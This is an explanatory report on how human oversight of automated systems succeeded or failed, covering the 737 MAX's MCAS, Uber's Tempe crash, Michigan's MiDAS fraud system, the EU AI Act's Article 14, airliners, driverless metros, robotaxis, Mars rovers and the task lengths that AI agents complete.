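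Boeing first designed MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed and limited each movement to 0.6 degrees. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Indonesia's accident investigators gave both limits in their 2019 report on the first of two crashes. The low-speed version also relied on one sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

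The larger limit made a slow response more dangerous. MCAS moved the stabiliser at about 0.27 degrees a second, so it reached the old limit of 0.6 degrees in just over two seconds and the new limit of 2.5 degrees in just over nine. A pilot who took 10 seconds to respond would have had 2.5 degrees to correct instead of 0.6.

Boeing had evidence that a pilot might take 10 seconds to respond. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, that figure was key in its early simulator trials, because regulators can class a failure as "catastrophic" and require special safeguards if pilots take at least 10 seconds to counter it. Boeing decided that pilots would react within four seconds, which helped to put the failure in a less severe category. It did not tell the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about these trials or repeat its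 safety assessments for the revised software.

The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the larger limit, but key certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training said they did not. Pilots had even less information, because their manual did not mention MCAS, as Good Morning America reported.

The captain and first officer of Lion Air Flight 610 met the system on 29 October 2018 without knowing that it existed. Their problem developed in stages:

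1. A faulty sensor gave a reading about 21 degrees too high. From take-off, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' instruments disagreed about speed and altitude.
2. The pilots retracted the wing flaps, which allowed MCAS to operate. It responded to the false reading by lowering the nose.
3. The captain raised the nose with a switch on his control column. This interrupted MCAS, but it started again five seconds after he released the switch.
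4. To stop it for good, the pilots had to identify the stabiliser as the problem and cut power to its motor. They had a procedure for a stabiliser that ran without stopping, but this one kept stopping and starting.
5. The captain corrected the movement more than 20 times and then handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were smaller. The aircraft dived into the sea, and all 189 people on board died.

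The correction in the third stage worked, which helped hide the problem. Each time the captain used the switch, the aircraft responded as he expected, while the alarms drew his attention elsewhere. Another crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they cut power to the motor and landed safely. Recovery was therefore possible, but it depended on someone making the right diagnosis amid several misleading warnings.

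After the crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded airlines of the procedure. On 10 March 2019, the crew of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX did cut the power, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back by hand. They restored the power, MCAS lowered the nose again, and 157 people died. US investigators thought Ethiopia's final report should have given more attention to the crew's failure to reduce thrust. If they are right, the crew contributed to the accident, but the accident also shows how little room for error there was, even for pilots who had received the warning.

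The EDPS uses the Boeing 737 MAX crashes to illustrate a poor division of labour, in which pilots came to distrust MCAS, an automated flight-control system, and hesitated to override it. This account fits the first crash poorly, because the Lion Air pilots had never heard of MCAS and the captain overrode it repeatedly.

The FAA was also supposed to oversee Boeing, but it delegated part of this work to Boeing employees. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which the majority's staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, found several cases in which these employees did not pass on important safety information because no rule required them to. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of them said they had experienced "undue pressure". FAA managers also sometimes overruled their own technical experts, although the committee's examples concerned rudder cables and lightning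 protection, not MCAS.

An FAA risk analysis after the first crash estimated that MCAS, if left unchanged, could cause more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's life of about 45 years. The agency did not ground the aircraft until after the second crash. The revised MCAS, which the FAA approved in November 2020, compares two sensors, acts only once in response to each high reading, and cannot overpower a pilot pulling on the control column. Boeing restored the pilots' ability to correct MCAS but kept most of the automation, and the system still acts without a pilot's command.

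### Three failed safeguards in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with a safety driver behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds from the car's data and cameras.

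| Seconds before impact | Uber's driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and begins a one-second delay before any braking, without an alert | Looks up at about this time |
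| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off as the driver takes over | Starts to steer |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph. Its sensors had tracked her for more than five seconds, but the system discarded the record of her earlier movements each time it reclassified her, so it could not predict her path. Uber's engineers had also not designed the system to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company's safety drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered such people.

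Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the system checked the hazard and the driver was supposed to take over, but the system gave her no signal that the second had begun. If the system still could not avoid a collision within its braking limits afterwards, the car would not brake hard even to soften the impact.

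An attentive driver would probably have had time to stop. The woman was in clear view 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away. At 44 mph, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes as hard as the police thought possible on that road needs about 51 metres to stop. But the safety driver had spent 34% of the trip looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show, and she looked up only about a second before impact.

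The Volvo also had its own collision warning and emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with these functions active and no response from the driver. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse. Uber and Volvo had considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. They solved both problems after the crash.

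Each safeguard was weak partly because Uber relied on another one. It accepted the braking delay because it expected the driver to respond, yet it did little to check that drivers were watching. Supervisors reviewed in-car video infrequently, usually only after somebody had reported a problem, but these checks still caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rules in under a year. Uber also cut the crew from two people to one in autumn 2017, after a new tablet made it easier to record events, and said the change allowed it to run more cars.

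The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, with Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak supervision of testing among the contributing factors. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The EDPS warns against using a human supervisor to absorb the blame for a badly designed system. The driver and Uber share the blame for the crash. The driver broke a clear rule, but she had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB called such distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation. Companies should expect a person's attention to wander when they leave that person alone to watch a mostly reliable machine.

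When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had removed the braking delay, kept Volvo's safety functions on, and put a second person back in each car. It had also installed a camera system that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. But it limited the cars to 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so it restored oversight partly by making the driving easier.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

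In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a computer system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. When the system found a conflict between a claimant's records and an employer's, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the claimant no longer used. If the claimant did not respond within about 10 days, MiDAS could find them guilty of fraud without anyone at the agency reviewing the case. Penalties could reach four times the disputed amount, and the agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

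The agency stopped making fully automatic findings in August 2015 and later reviewed its past cases. The journalist Robert Charette reported the results in the magazine IEEE Spectrum in 2018.

| Who made the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

An earlier review of 22,427 automatic findings had put the error rate at 93%. Later figures showed about 34,000 people wrongly accused through automation alone, and nearly 10,000 more in cases with some human involvement.

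The comparison suggests that staff caught errors that the computer would have let through, but nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random. Claimants who answered the questionnaire may have been more likely to get a human review, and they may have differed from those who never saw it. If staff had confirmed every case that reached them, and 56% of those cases were real fraud compared with 15% of the automatic ones, the table would look the same even though staff had caught no errors.

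"Some human involvement" could also mean anything from a full investigation to a mouse click. The reviews included only people the agency had accused, so the table cannot show whether staff let more real fraud go unpunished.

Whatever the reason for the gap, the error rate with human involvement was still 44%, which is far too high for an accusation of fraud. The system gave staff a conclusion to check, and under the agency's rules, silence could count as evidence of guilt. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated demands for supposedly overpaid welfare between 2016 and 2019, had a similar weakness. According to the EDPS, staff were formally responsible for reviewing the debt notices, but many approved them without a proper check because management set volume targets.

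### Laws that require a person

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the result.

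The word "solely" creates a loophole, because an organisation might escape the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. European data protection authorities closed part of it with guidance that requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed another part by holding that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as the decision if a bank relies heavily on it when refusing a loan.

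Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits, to build them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 delayed most of them until 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products until August 2028.

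In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are often unable to perform the oversight required of them. He also argued that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, because a human reviewer appears to make them safe. He proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and provide evidence that its form of oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow it.

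Much of the evidence EDPS collected supports Green's first objection. In a 2023 study, 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Wrong suggestions significantly reduced their accuracy, regardless of their experience. Explanations do not always help. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, simple explanations attached to bad advice about antidepressants led to worse choices. Another study found that 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending were no more likely to follow a fair AI system than a biased one.

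Organisations can also prevent reviewers from using the power they formally have. Advisers in Poland's job centres could change the category that an algorithm gave each unemployed person, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or banned changes.

The EDPS is more hopeful than Green. Its four conditions for effective oversight include real authority, which the Polish advisers lacked, and suitable intentions, which the Robodebt staff lacked. The briefing suggests ways to meet these conditions, such as having two reviewers judge a case independently, or having a reviewer record a decision before seeing the computer's. Airports already use a promising method in baggage screening, where software occasionally inserts a picture of a fictional weapon into an X-ray image. This keeps the screeners alert and measures how many threats they miss.

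A similar test could supply the evidence that Green wants. Michigan's agency might have mixed 100 claims that it knew to be honest into its staff's work. If staff had confirmed 40 of them as fraud, the agency would have known that its human check was failing before it accused anyone. The two positions then differ mainly over timing and the burden of proof. Green would not let the agency start until it had such evidence, whereas most of the EDPS's advice concerns how to run oversight well once an organisation has decided to automate. Requiring the evidence first is safer where a mistake can ruin somebody before an audit finds it. The EDPS's conditions are still useful, because an agency that fails the test can use them to work out what to fix.

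### Whether Article 14 allows agents that act alone

*Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), a guide to AI rules for industry, describes a "human oversight paradox" in which the demand for human control conflicts with the autonomous nature of AI systems. Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally avoids a direct conflict because it does not require a person to approve every action. It allows a person to be on the loop, watching a system that acts alone, and its reference to the "level of autonomy" implies that some high-risk systems will be highly autonomous. One exception is the identification of people from biometric data such as faces, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

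The word "effectively" is hard to apply in practice because a reviewer can oversee an agent well and still miss most of its wrong decisions. Suppose an agent screens 1,000 job applications a day and wrongly rejects 20 good candidates. A reviewer who spends six minutes on each case can check 80 in an eight-hour day. If the reviewer picks cases at random and recognises every mistake, there is about an 81% chance of finding at least one of the 20 on the first day. The company therefore soon learns that something is wrong and can stop the agent. But the reviewer catches fewer than two of the day's 20 mistakes on average, and the other candidates still lose their chance.

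The company could hire 12 more reviewers, or let the agent accept candidates alone and send every rejection to a person. The second option limits the agent's autonomy only where a mistake would harm the applicant most, and it fits Article 22 of the GDPR better. But if the agent rejects 900 applicants a day, the company would still need nearly as many reviewers.

A stop button cannot undo what an agent has already done, such as sending rejection letters or paying the wrong people. To comply in substance, a developer would have to set delays or limits on irreversible actions before the agent starts. Article 14 is therefore compatible with agents that act alone, but only if their deployers accept limits on speed, scale or irreversible actions, or pay for more staff. Agents that do ordinary office work or write software usually fall outside the high-risk categories, so Article 14 does not settle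 how to oversee them. Like the US market access rule, Article 14 could also produce compliance only on paper if companies list their controls without testing them.

### Separating autonomy from removed checks

We can separate the causes by asking what would have happened if people had kept their check on the machine without reducing its autonomy.

| Case | Loss that came with autonomy | Loss that people added |
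|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | The beam delivered its dose faster than an operator could react | AECL left out the interlocks and dismissed warnings |
| 737 MAX | MCAS moved the stabiliser without a pilot's command | Boeing relied on one sensor, did not reassess the larger limit and left MCAS out of the manual |
| Tempe | The driver's attention faded while the car drove itself | Uber turned off Volvo's braking, delayed its own and cut the crew to one |
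| MiDAS | Nobody judged an automatic case before the penalty | The agency treated silence as guilt and gave staff a weak basis for review |

Most of the loss in the Therac-25 and Tempe cases came from removing checks. The Therac-20 had the same software error and hurt nobody, and Volvo's simulation suggests that its automatic brakes would have prevented the death or made the impact much gentler. The Therac-20's safeguard was also automatic, so restoring these checks did not require the machine to do less. Concealment mattered most with MCAS, because pilots cannot diagnose a system that the manual leaves out. But the second crash shows that telling pilots about MCAS was not enough while it could still act repeatedly on one false reading.

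Understaffing is harder to separate from autonomy, because organisations often automate to employ fewer people. Uber could have kept two people in each car without making the car less autonomous, but it chose one so that it could test more cars. If a machine is worth buying only when it saves the cost of its supervisors, oversight is lost because of the business case rather than the technology, and a better display or a new interlock will not remove the incentive to cut staff.

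The harm from autonomy itself is clearest in MiDAS. No person judged an automatic finding before the agency issued it, and later corrections came too late for people who had lost wages before they could appeal. Putting a person back into the process would have restored that judgement, but the 44% error rate in cases with some human involvement suggests that the person would also have needed better evidence, more time and a different rule for claimants who did not respond.

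## How autonomy and control go together in deployed machines

The amount of control people keep over automated machines looks different in routine operation than in accidents. Airliners, driverless metros, cars and Mars rovers all have operating records long enough to examine.

### Airliners

On a modern airliner, the pilots enter a route into a computer called the flight management system. The autopilot steers along the route and an automatic throttle sets the engine power. The pilots choose which of these functions to use, and air traffic controllers can change the route by radio. Either pilot can disconnect the autopilot at once by pressing a button, but noticing that something is wrong can take much longer.

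Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts jet airliners into four generations by their technology. It counts an accident as fatal if it kills or seriously injures anyone, and averages accident rates over ten years.

| Generation | Main change | Fatal accidents per million flights | Ten years ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, from 1952 | Dials and early autopilots | 2.45 | Early 1980s |
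| Second, from 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 | Late 2000s |
| Third, from 1980 | Electronic displays, computerised navigation, terrain warnings | 0.14 | 2025 |
| Fourth, from 1988 | Computers that limit dangerous manoeuvres | 0.04 | 2025 |

The last rate is about a sixtieth of the first, but automation does not account for the whole drop. The two rates are more than 40 years apart, and Airbus also credits better training, regulation and safety culture. Comparing the third and fourth generations is fairer because their rates cover the same ten years. The third generation's rate is 3.5 times the fourth's.

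Airbus has an interest in that comparison, since its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. It also places the Boeing 737 MAX in the third generation, so the two MCAS crashes count against the older group, but they explain little of the gap. Third-generation jets made about 14 million flights in 2025. If that was a typical year, a rate of 0.14 per million flights means about 20 fatal accidents in the decade, and leaving out two would lower the rate only to about 0.13.

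The fatal accident rate for a single year depends heavily on which accidents and flights the analyst counts. Airbus recorded three fatal accidents in 35.2 million flights in 2025, or 0.09 per million. It left out the Air India crash that June because investigators had not yet established the cause. IATA, the airlines' trade body, included that crash and covered more flights. It counted eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights, or about 0.21 per million, according to newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026).

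Separating the accidents by type makes automation's contribution clearer. Crashes in which pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground or water were 87% rarer in the third generation than in the second, which Airbus credits to navigation displays and automatic terrain warnings. These devices show pilots where they are and warn them of a mountain ahead, but the pilots still do the flying, so this part of the gain came from automation that improved human oversight.

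The fourth generation of aircraft gave the machine more authority. Its computers interpret the pilot's movements of the controls and can prevent the aircraft from flying too slowly or banking too steeply. Fatal accidents from loss of control in flight were 91% rarer than in the third generation, and Airbus' *Accident Rates* records none in fourth-generation aircraft in the decade to 2025. The computers can overrule the pilots only at the edge of safe flight. The arrangement resembles the warehouse manager's cap, except that the machine sets the limit and the people choose freely within it.

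Pilots also prevent accidents that would otherwise enter these statistics. Regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and researchers wrote the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) for the US Federal Aviation Administration, drawing on observations of 9,155 ordinary flights. Only one in ten of those flights went as the pilots had first entered it into the computer, and an equipment malfunction posed a threat on one in five. The working group concluded that the aviation system is designed to rely on pilots to manage such risks. The low accident rate therefore reflects people and automation working together, and nobody can tell from it how much the automation contributed.

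The group also reviewed 26 accidents. Errors in manual flying played a part in over 60% of them, and in over half, the pilots were out of the loop and unprepared to take over. The group chose accidents that involved managing the flight path, so these shares do not show how often automation leads to a crash. Many of its interviewees thought pilots' manual skills were fading, as Bainbridge predicted, but few could offer direct evidence because airlines seldom measure those skills.

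Pilots who abandon a landing have to add power, climb away and reset the aircraft in a few seconds. Crews did this in only 3% of the unstable approaches that observers recorded, and when they did, they exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps, 98% of the time. Lack of practice may be only part of the reason they exceeded limits, because the manoeuvre is hard as well as rare.

Understanding the autopilot mattered as much as watching it. Some airlines require pilots to call out each change in the autopilot's mode, but crews who did so could still misunderstand what it was doing. The crews who avoided confusion had worked out what it would do next. The group recommended better training in autopilot modes and regular opportunities to fly by hand.

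### Driverless metros

Airlines keep control of highly automated planes by paying for two trained pilots in each one. Some metro trains, by contrast, run with no staff on board. Software starts the train, sets its speed, keeps it a safe distance from the train ahead and opens the doors at the platform. Lille, in northern France, opened one of the first such lines in 1983. By 2018, the public transport association UITP had counted 64 fully automated lines in 42 cities, with just over 1,000 km of track.

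A metro driver looks out for people on the track and deals with emergencies. Builders made the first job largely unnecessary by using tunnels and fences to keep people away from the trains. Many stations also have platform doors that open only when a train has stopped behind them. Vancouver's SkyTrain launched without platform doors and used sensors that stop trains when something enters the track.

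Control-room staff took over much of the second job. They watch cameras, talk to passengers, hold trains at stations and cut the power, while other staff travel the line and can reach a stranded train. An automatic protection system brakes a train that goes too fast. People's slow reactions matter less than in a cockpit because a train can usually stop safely by itself. A fire in a tunnel is an exception, since it's often safer to continue to the next station.

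Restricting the environment in this way can increase both autonomy and control. Paris fitted platform doors to Metro Line 1, which had opened in 1900, before it introduced driverless trains there in 2011. When a crowd builds up, the control room can now add trains without having to find drivers.

Platform doors make it hard to tell how much of the safety of driverless lines comes from the software, because the doors protect passengers whether or not the train has a driver. In Seoul, where most metro trains had drivers, Chung and colleagues (2016) found that platform doors reduced suicides at stations by 89%. Anyone who simply compared driverless lines with older ones would attribute much of the doors' effect to the software.

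Driverless trains can still fail on a closed track. In June 2019 a driverless train in Yokohama left a terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers about 25 metres away, injuring more than a dozen people. A broken wire had stopped the command to change direction from reaching the motors. Control-room staff had almost no time to respond, so only an automatic check could have helped.

### Cars with and without a driver

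Nobody can fence off an ordinary street, so a car has to handle whatever enters the street. With partial automation, a driver stays at the wheel and can brake or steer within a second or two if they are watching. In principle, this is much closer oversight than a metro has.

In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, both funded by US insurers, compared the crash records of Nissan and BMW cars with and without partial automation. They found no convincing evidence that it prevented crashes. Cars with partial automation usually also have features that do prevent crashes, such as automatic emergency braking, so comparing them with older cars would make partial automation look more effective than it is.

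The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, reviewed 956 reported crashes in its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which it closed in 2024. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to respond. These figures can't be used to calculate a crash rate because they leave out the crashes that drivers prevented. They do show that having a person in the driver's seat with working controls is not enough to ensure that avoidable crashes are prevented.

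Waymo's taxis have nobody at the wheel, and a remote assistant could not react in time to prevent most collisions. In a peer-reviewed 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues compared the taxis with human drivers of similar vehicles on the same types of road in the same areas. The paper covered 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025.

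Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death than human drivers did. Injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions were 96% less common (95% confidence interval 87 to 99%), the largest reduction of any type. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo's cars.

Waymo employees wrote the study and the company supplied the mileage, though the crash data came from federally required reports. The human drivers included drunk and exhausted ones, so the study does not compare Waymo with a sober professional. It also cannot settle the risk of death, because the cars had covered less than the roughly 80 million miles that American drivers travel per fatality.

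The two sets of findings are not directly comparable, because insurers compared privately owned cars with similar cars, whereas Waymo's staff compared taxis in chosen parts of four cities with human drivers in general. But the evidence for a safety benefit is stronger for the cars with less human supervision on the road. Their safety in a sudden emergency depends on testing beforehand and corrections afterwards.

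One software update can correct every car in a fleet, which isn't possible with human drivers, but the update has to work. In late 2025, Austin's school district reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, at least five of them after a change meant to prevent this. Waymo then recalled its software to fix the problem.

### Remote assistance and the San Francisco power cut

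Waymo averages roughly one remote assistant for every 43 cars across its whole fleet. Waymo (2026) reported over 400,000 rides a week in February, or about 34 rides an hour for each assistant on duty. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), about half of these assistants were in the Philippines and half in the United States.

Most of Waymo's remote assistance workers can only advise its cars. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that only a US-based response team could move a stopped car. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that Waymo told Congress it had never used remote staff for this on American roads. If advice does not help a stuck car, somebody usually has to go to it.

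The power cut of 20 December 2025 tested this arrangement, as requests for confirmation came in faster than staff could answer them. Waymo blamed the delays on this backlog in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, and stated that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars therefore waited for human permission at many junctions but did not need it at every one. Even if all 1,593 long stops that Waymo later reported had been at dark signals, the cars would have made between four and five crossings for each stop.

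An average staffing ratio, like the fan-out formula, is a poor guide when many cars need help at once. Suppose each answer takes 30 seconds, and each of the 829 cars that operated in the affected area sends a request every two minutes. Seventy assistants who do nothing else can answer 140 requests a minute, but about 415 arrive. These times are invented, but they show how a team with time to spare on a normal day can fall behind within minutes.

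Waymo's January filing supports its first account of the cause and adds that over 96% of the long stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and that staff or others retrieved the rest by hand. The two accounts differ slightly on why Waymo suspended the service. In December it emphasised the city's request that residents stay off the streets, but in the filing it put more weight on the delayed answers and the congestion they added to.

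City officials described more serious consequences. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reported from a public hearing in March 2026 that Waymo cars had delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires. It counted at least 63 manual retrievals, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage. Its figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis conflicts with Waymo's figure of 829 cars, and is probably a count of stops rather than vehicles. Waymo had told the regulator that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for it to address, which is hard to reconcile with a delayed ambulance.

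Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cause was an "operational management failure" and apparently not a fault in the cars' software. That is a persuasive explanation for the backlog, since the cars were following a rule Waymo had set when its fleet was smaller. But the design of the cars also mattered. According to an analysis from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, some robotaxis were blocking others. Assistants who help each car separately may be unable to clear such a jam, because the cars have to move in the right order.

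Waymo relaxed the old rule and added staff alerts and a way to mark regions without power. At the hearing it also described better training for its emergency hotline and a way of ranking urgent problems. Most of these changes reduce the need for human help or direct that help better. Company representatives declined to say when Waymo would have more capacity to respond. Missy Cummings, whose drone experiment with Mitchell measured how long operators took to notice problems, told Insurance Journal (2025) that regulators need to control how robotaxi companies use remote assistance.

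The same power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). More assistants would not help a car that cannot reach them, so the car has to be able to get out of the way by itself.

### Planetary rovers

Nobody on Earth can steer a Mars rover live, because a radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to travel each way. NASA's Perseverance rover can cover about 150 metres an hour on flat ground. If a signal takes 10 minutes each way, the rover can travel 50 metres between sending a picture of a rock and receiving a command to stop. The delay is usually much longer, because the team normally sends one set of commands for each Martian day.

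The operators therefore make their decisions in advance. They study pictures of the ground, choose a destination, mark areas that the rover must not enter and set limits, such as how far it may tilt. As it drives, the rover photographs the terrain, maps the hazards and picks a path between them. If it reaches a limit, it stops and waits for instructions. A serious fault puts it into *safe mode*, in which it suspends its scientific work and uses its power to stay warm and in contact with Earth.

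Perseverance used its own navigation system to check the ground for 88% of the 17.7 km it drove in its first Martian year, Verma and colleagues reported in *Science Robotics* in 2023. An earlier rover, Opportunity, had covered only 2.4 km this way in 14 years. Perseverance's longest drive without human review was about 700 metres.

NASA has since automated part of the planning too. For two drives in December 2025, an AI model chose the intermediate points on the route, which had been the human planners' job. Engineers ran the commands through a simulated copy of the rover before sending them to Mars.

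Checking in advance works well because the rover is slow and can almost always stop safely. Its mistakes can still be permanent, as when an older rover, Spirit, sank into soft sand in 2009 and never got out. Landing leaves much less room for error. Perseverance took about seven minutes to descend through the atmosphere, but its signals took more than 11 to reach Earth, so the descent was over before the controllers learned it had begun. The team that closely controlled the rover's driving therefore had no control over its landing once the descent started.

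Human intervention can also make things worse. Smith, Mott and Williams, in *Robot, Take the Joystick*, interviewed five people who worked for different space companies. One had let people abort an operation to increase their trust in the system, although aborting at the wrong moment could put the whole operation at greater risk. Another had given astronauts a part in running a system that did not need them, so that they would feel involved. Five interviews are too few to show how common this is, but in the second case the human role clearly added little oversight.

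Several interviewees planned to start new missions with more human control and extend the robot's autonomy after testing it in space. This way, people supervise the robot most closely while they are still learning how it behaves, and engineers get a record they can use to set later limits.

### Features that accompany high autonomy and high control

The machines differ most in what happens when nobody intervenes.

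| Machine | Speed of action | Reversibility | Restriction of the environment | Form of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | Seconds to minutes | Pilots can change course but cannot stop in flight | Controlled airspace and prepared runways | Two pilots on board, plus air traffic control |
| Driverless metro | Seconds | The train can usually stop safely; a collision is permanent | Closed track, often with platform doors | Automatic protection and control-room staff |
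| Car with partial automation | Fractions of a second to seconds | The car can usually stop; a crash is permanent | Often little beyond the driver's choice of road | One driver who must watch constantly |
| Driverless taxi | Fractions of a second to seconds | The car can usually stop but may block a road; a crash is permanent | Approved service areas on open streets | Remote advice on request, fleet-wide controls and updates |
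| Mars rover while driving | Minutes to hours | The rover can usually stop and wait; getting stuck may be permanent | No traffic; forbidden areas marked in advance | Goals and limits set beforehand, results reviewed later |

High autonomy and high control occur together most clearly in metros and in rovers that are driving. Both can reach a safe state without waiting for a person, and both work within limits that people can define beforehand, such as a fence around a track or a line on a map of Mars. An airliner cannot stop in flight, so it needs more skilled people nearby. A driverless taxi can stop, but stopping on an open street may cause harm, and the company then needs enough staff to move many cars at once.

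Other forms of control can replace much of what a live human supervisor does, but not all of it. Metro staff still rescue passengers, and rover teams still decide where the rovers go. The more unusual the situation, the more these machines depend on people who understand them, so the working group's concern about pilots' skills matters even though the accident rate is very low.

These cases cannot show how often autonomy and control rise together, because they were chosen partly for their good records. Suppose 20 industries had automated dangerous work and only four had done it well. If all four used remote staff and restricted areas, those practices might look like the causes of success, but the 16 that failed might have used them too.

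Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, shows the danger of this reasoning. It also ran driverless cars in limited parts of San Francisco. In 2023 it said it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, which was more assistants per car than Waymo had. That October, one of its cars hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 metres as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in 2024.

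It is also uncertain whether autonomy improves control or good control leads people to allow autonomy. Cities usually approve driverless trains only after the builders have secured the track, and NASA extends a rover's autonomy after testing it. In such cases people allowed more autonomy because they already had good control, so the two would appear together even if autonomy itself made control harder. In the Tempe and MCAS crashes, which happened in two of these same domains, companies had extended the machine's authority before they had good control of it.

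## What the use of AI agents shows

An AI agent that writes software may take hundreds of steps between human decisions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe current agents as combining a large AI model with memory and tools. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair the checkout page of an online shop. The model reads the request and proposes a first step, such as opening a file. Ordinary software carries out the step and returns the result, which the model uses to propose the next step. The agent may search the code, change it, run a test and try again if the test fails. It stops when it has finished, needs an answer or reaches an action that requires permission.

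A programmer using an AI agent can approve each step, watch and interrupt, or look only at the result. Many teams have a further check before new code reaches customers. The programmer submits the changes as a *pull request*, and a colleague can review them before anyone *merges* them into the shared code. Companies keep records of these checks, so researchers can study how people supervise machines in their ordinary work rather than in a laboratory imitation of it.

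### The length of task that agents can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that METR expects the model to complete half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, has agents attempt the same ones, and fits a curve relating each model's success rate to task length. In January 2026, it published new estimates based on 228 tasks (METR, 2026).

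| Model | Release | Time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |

The horizon of the best models has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. The slower rate multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 in a year, and the faster one by about 17. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, so its later figures differ somewhat from these.

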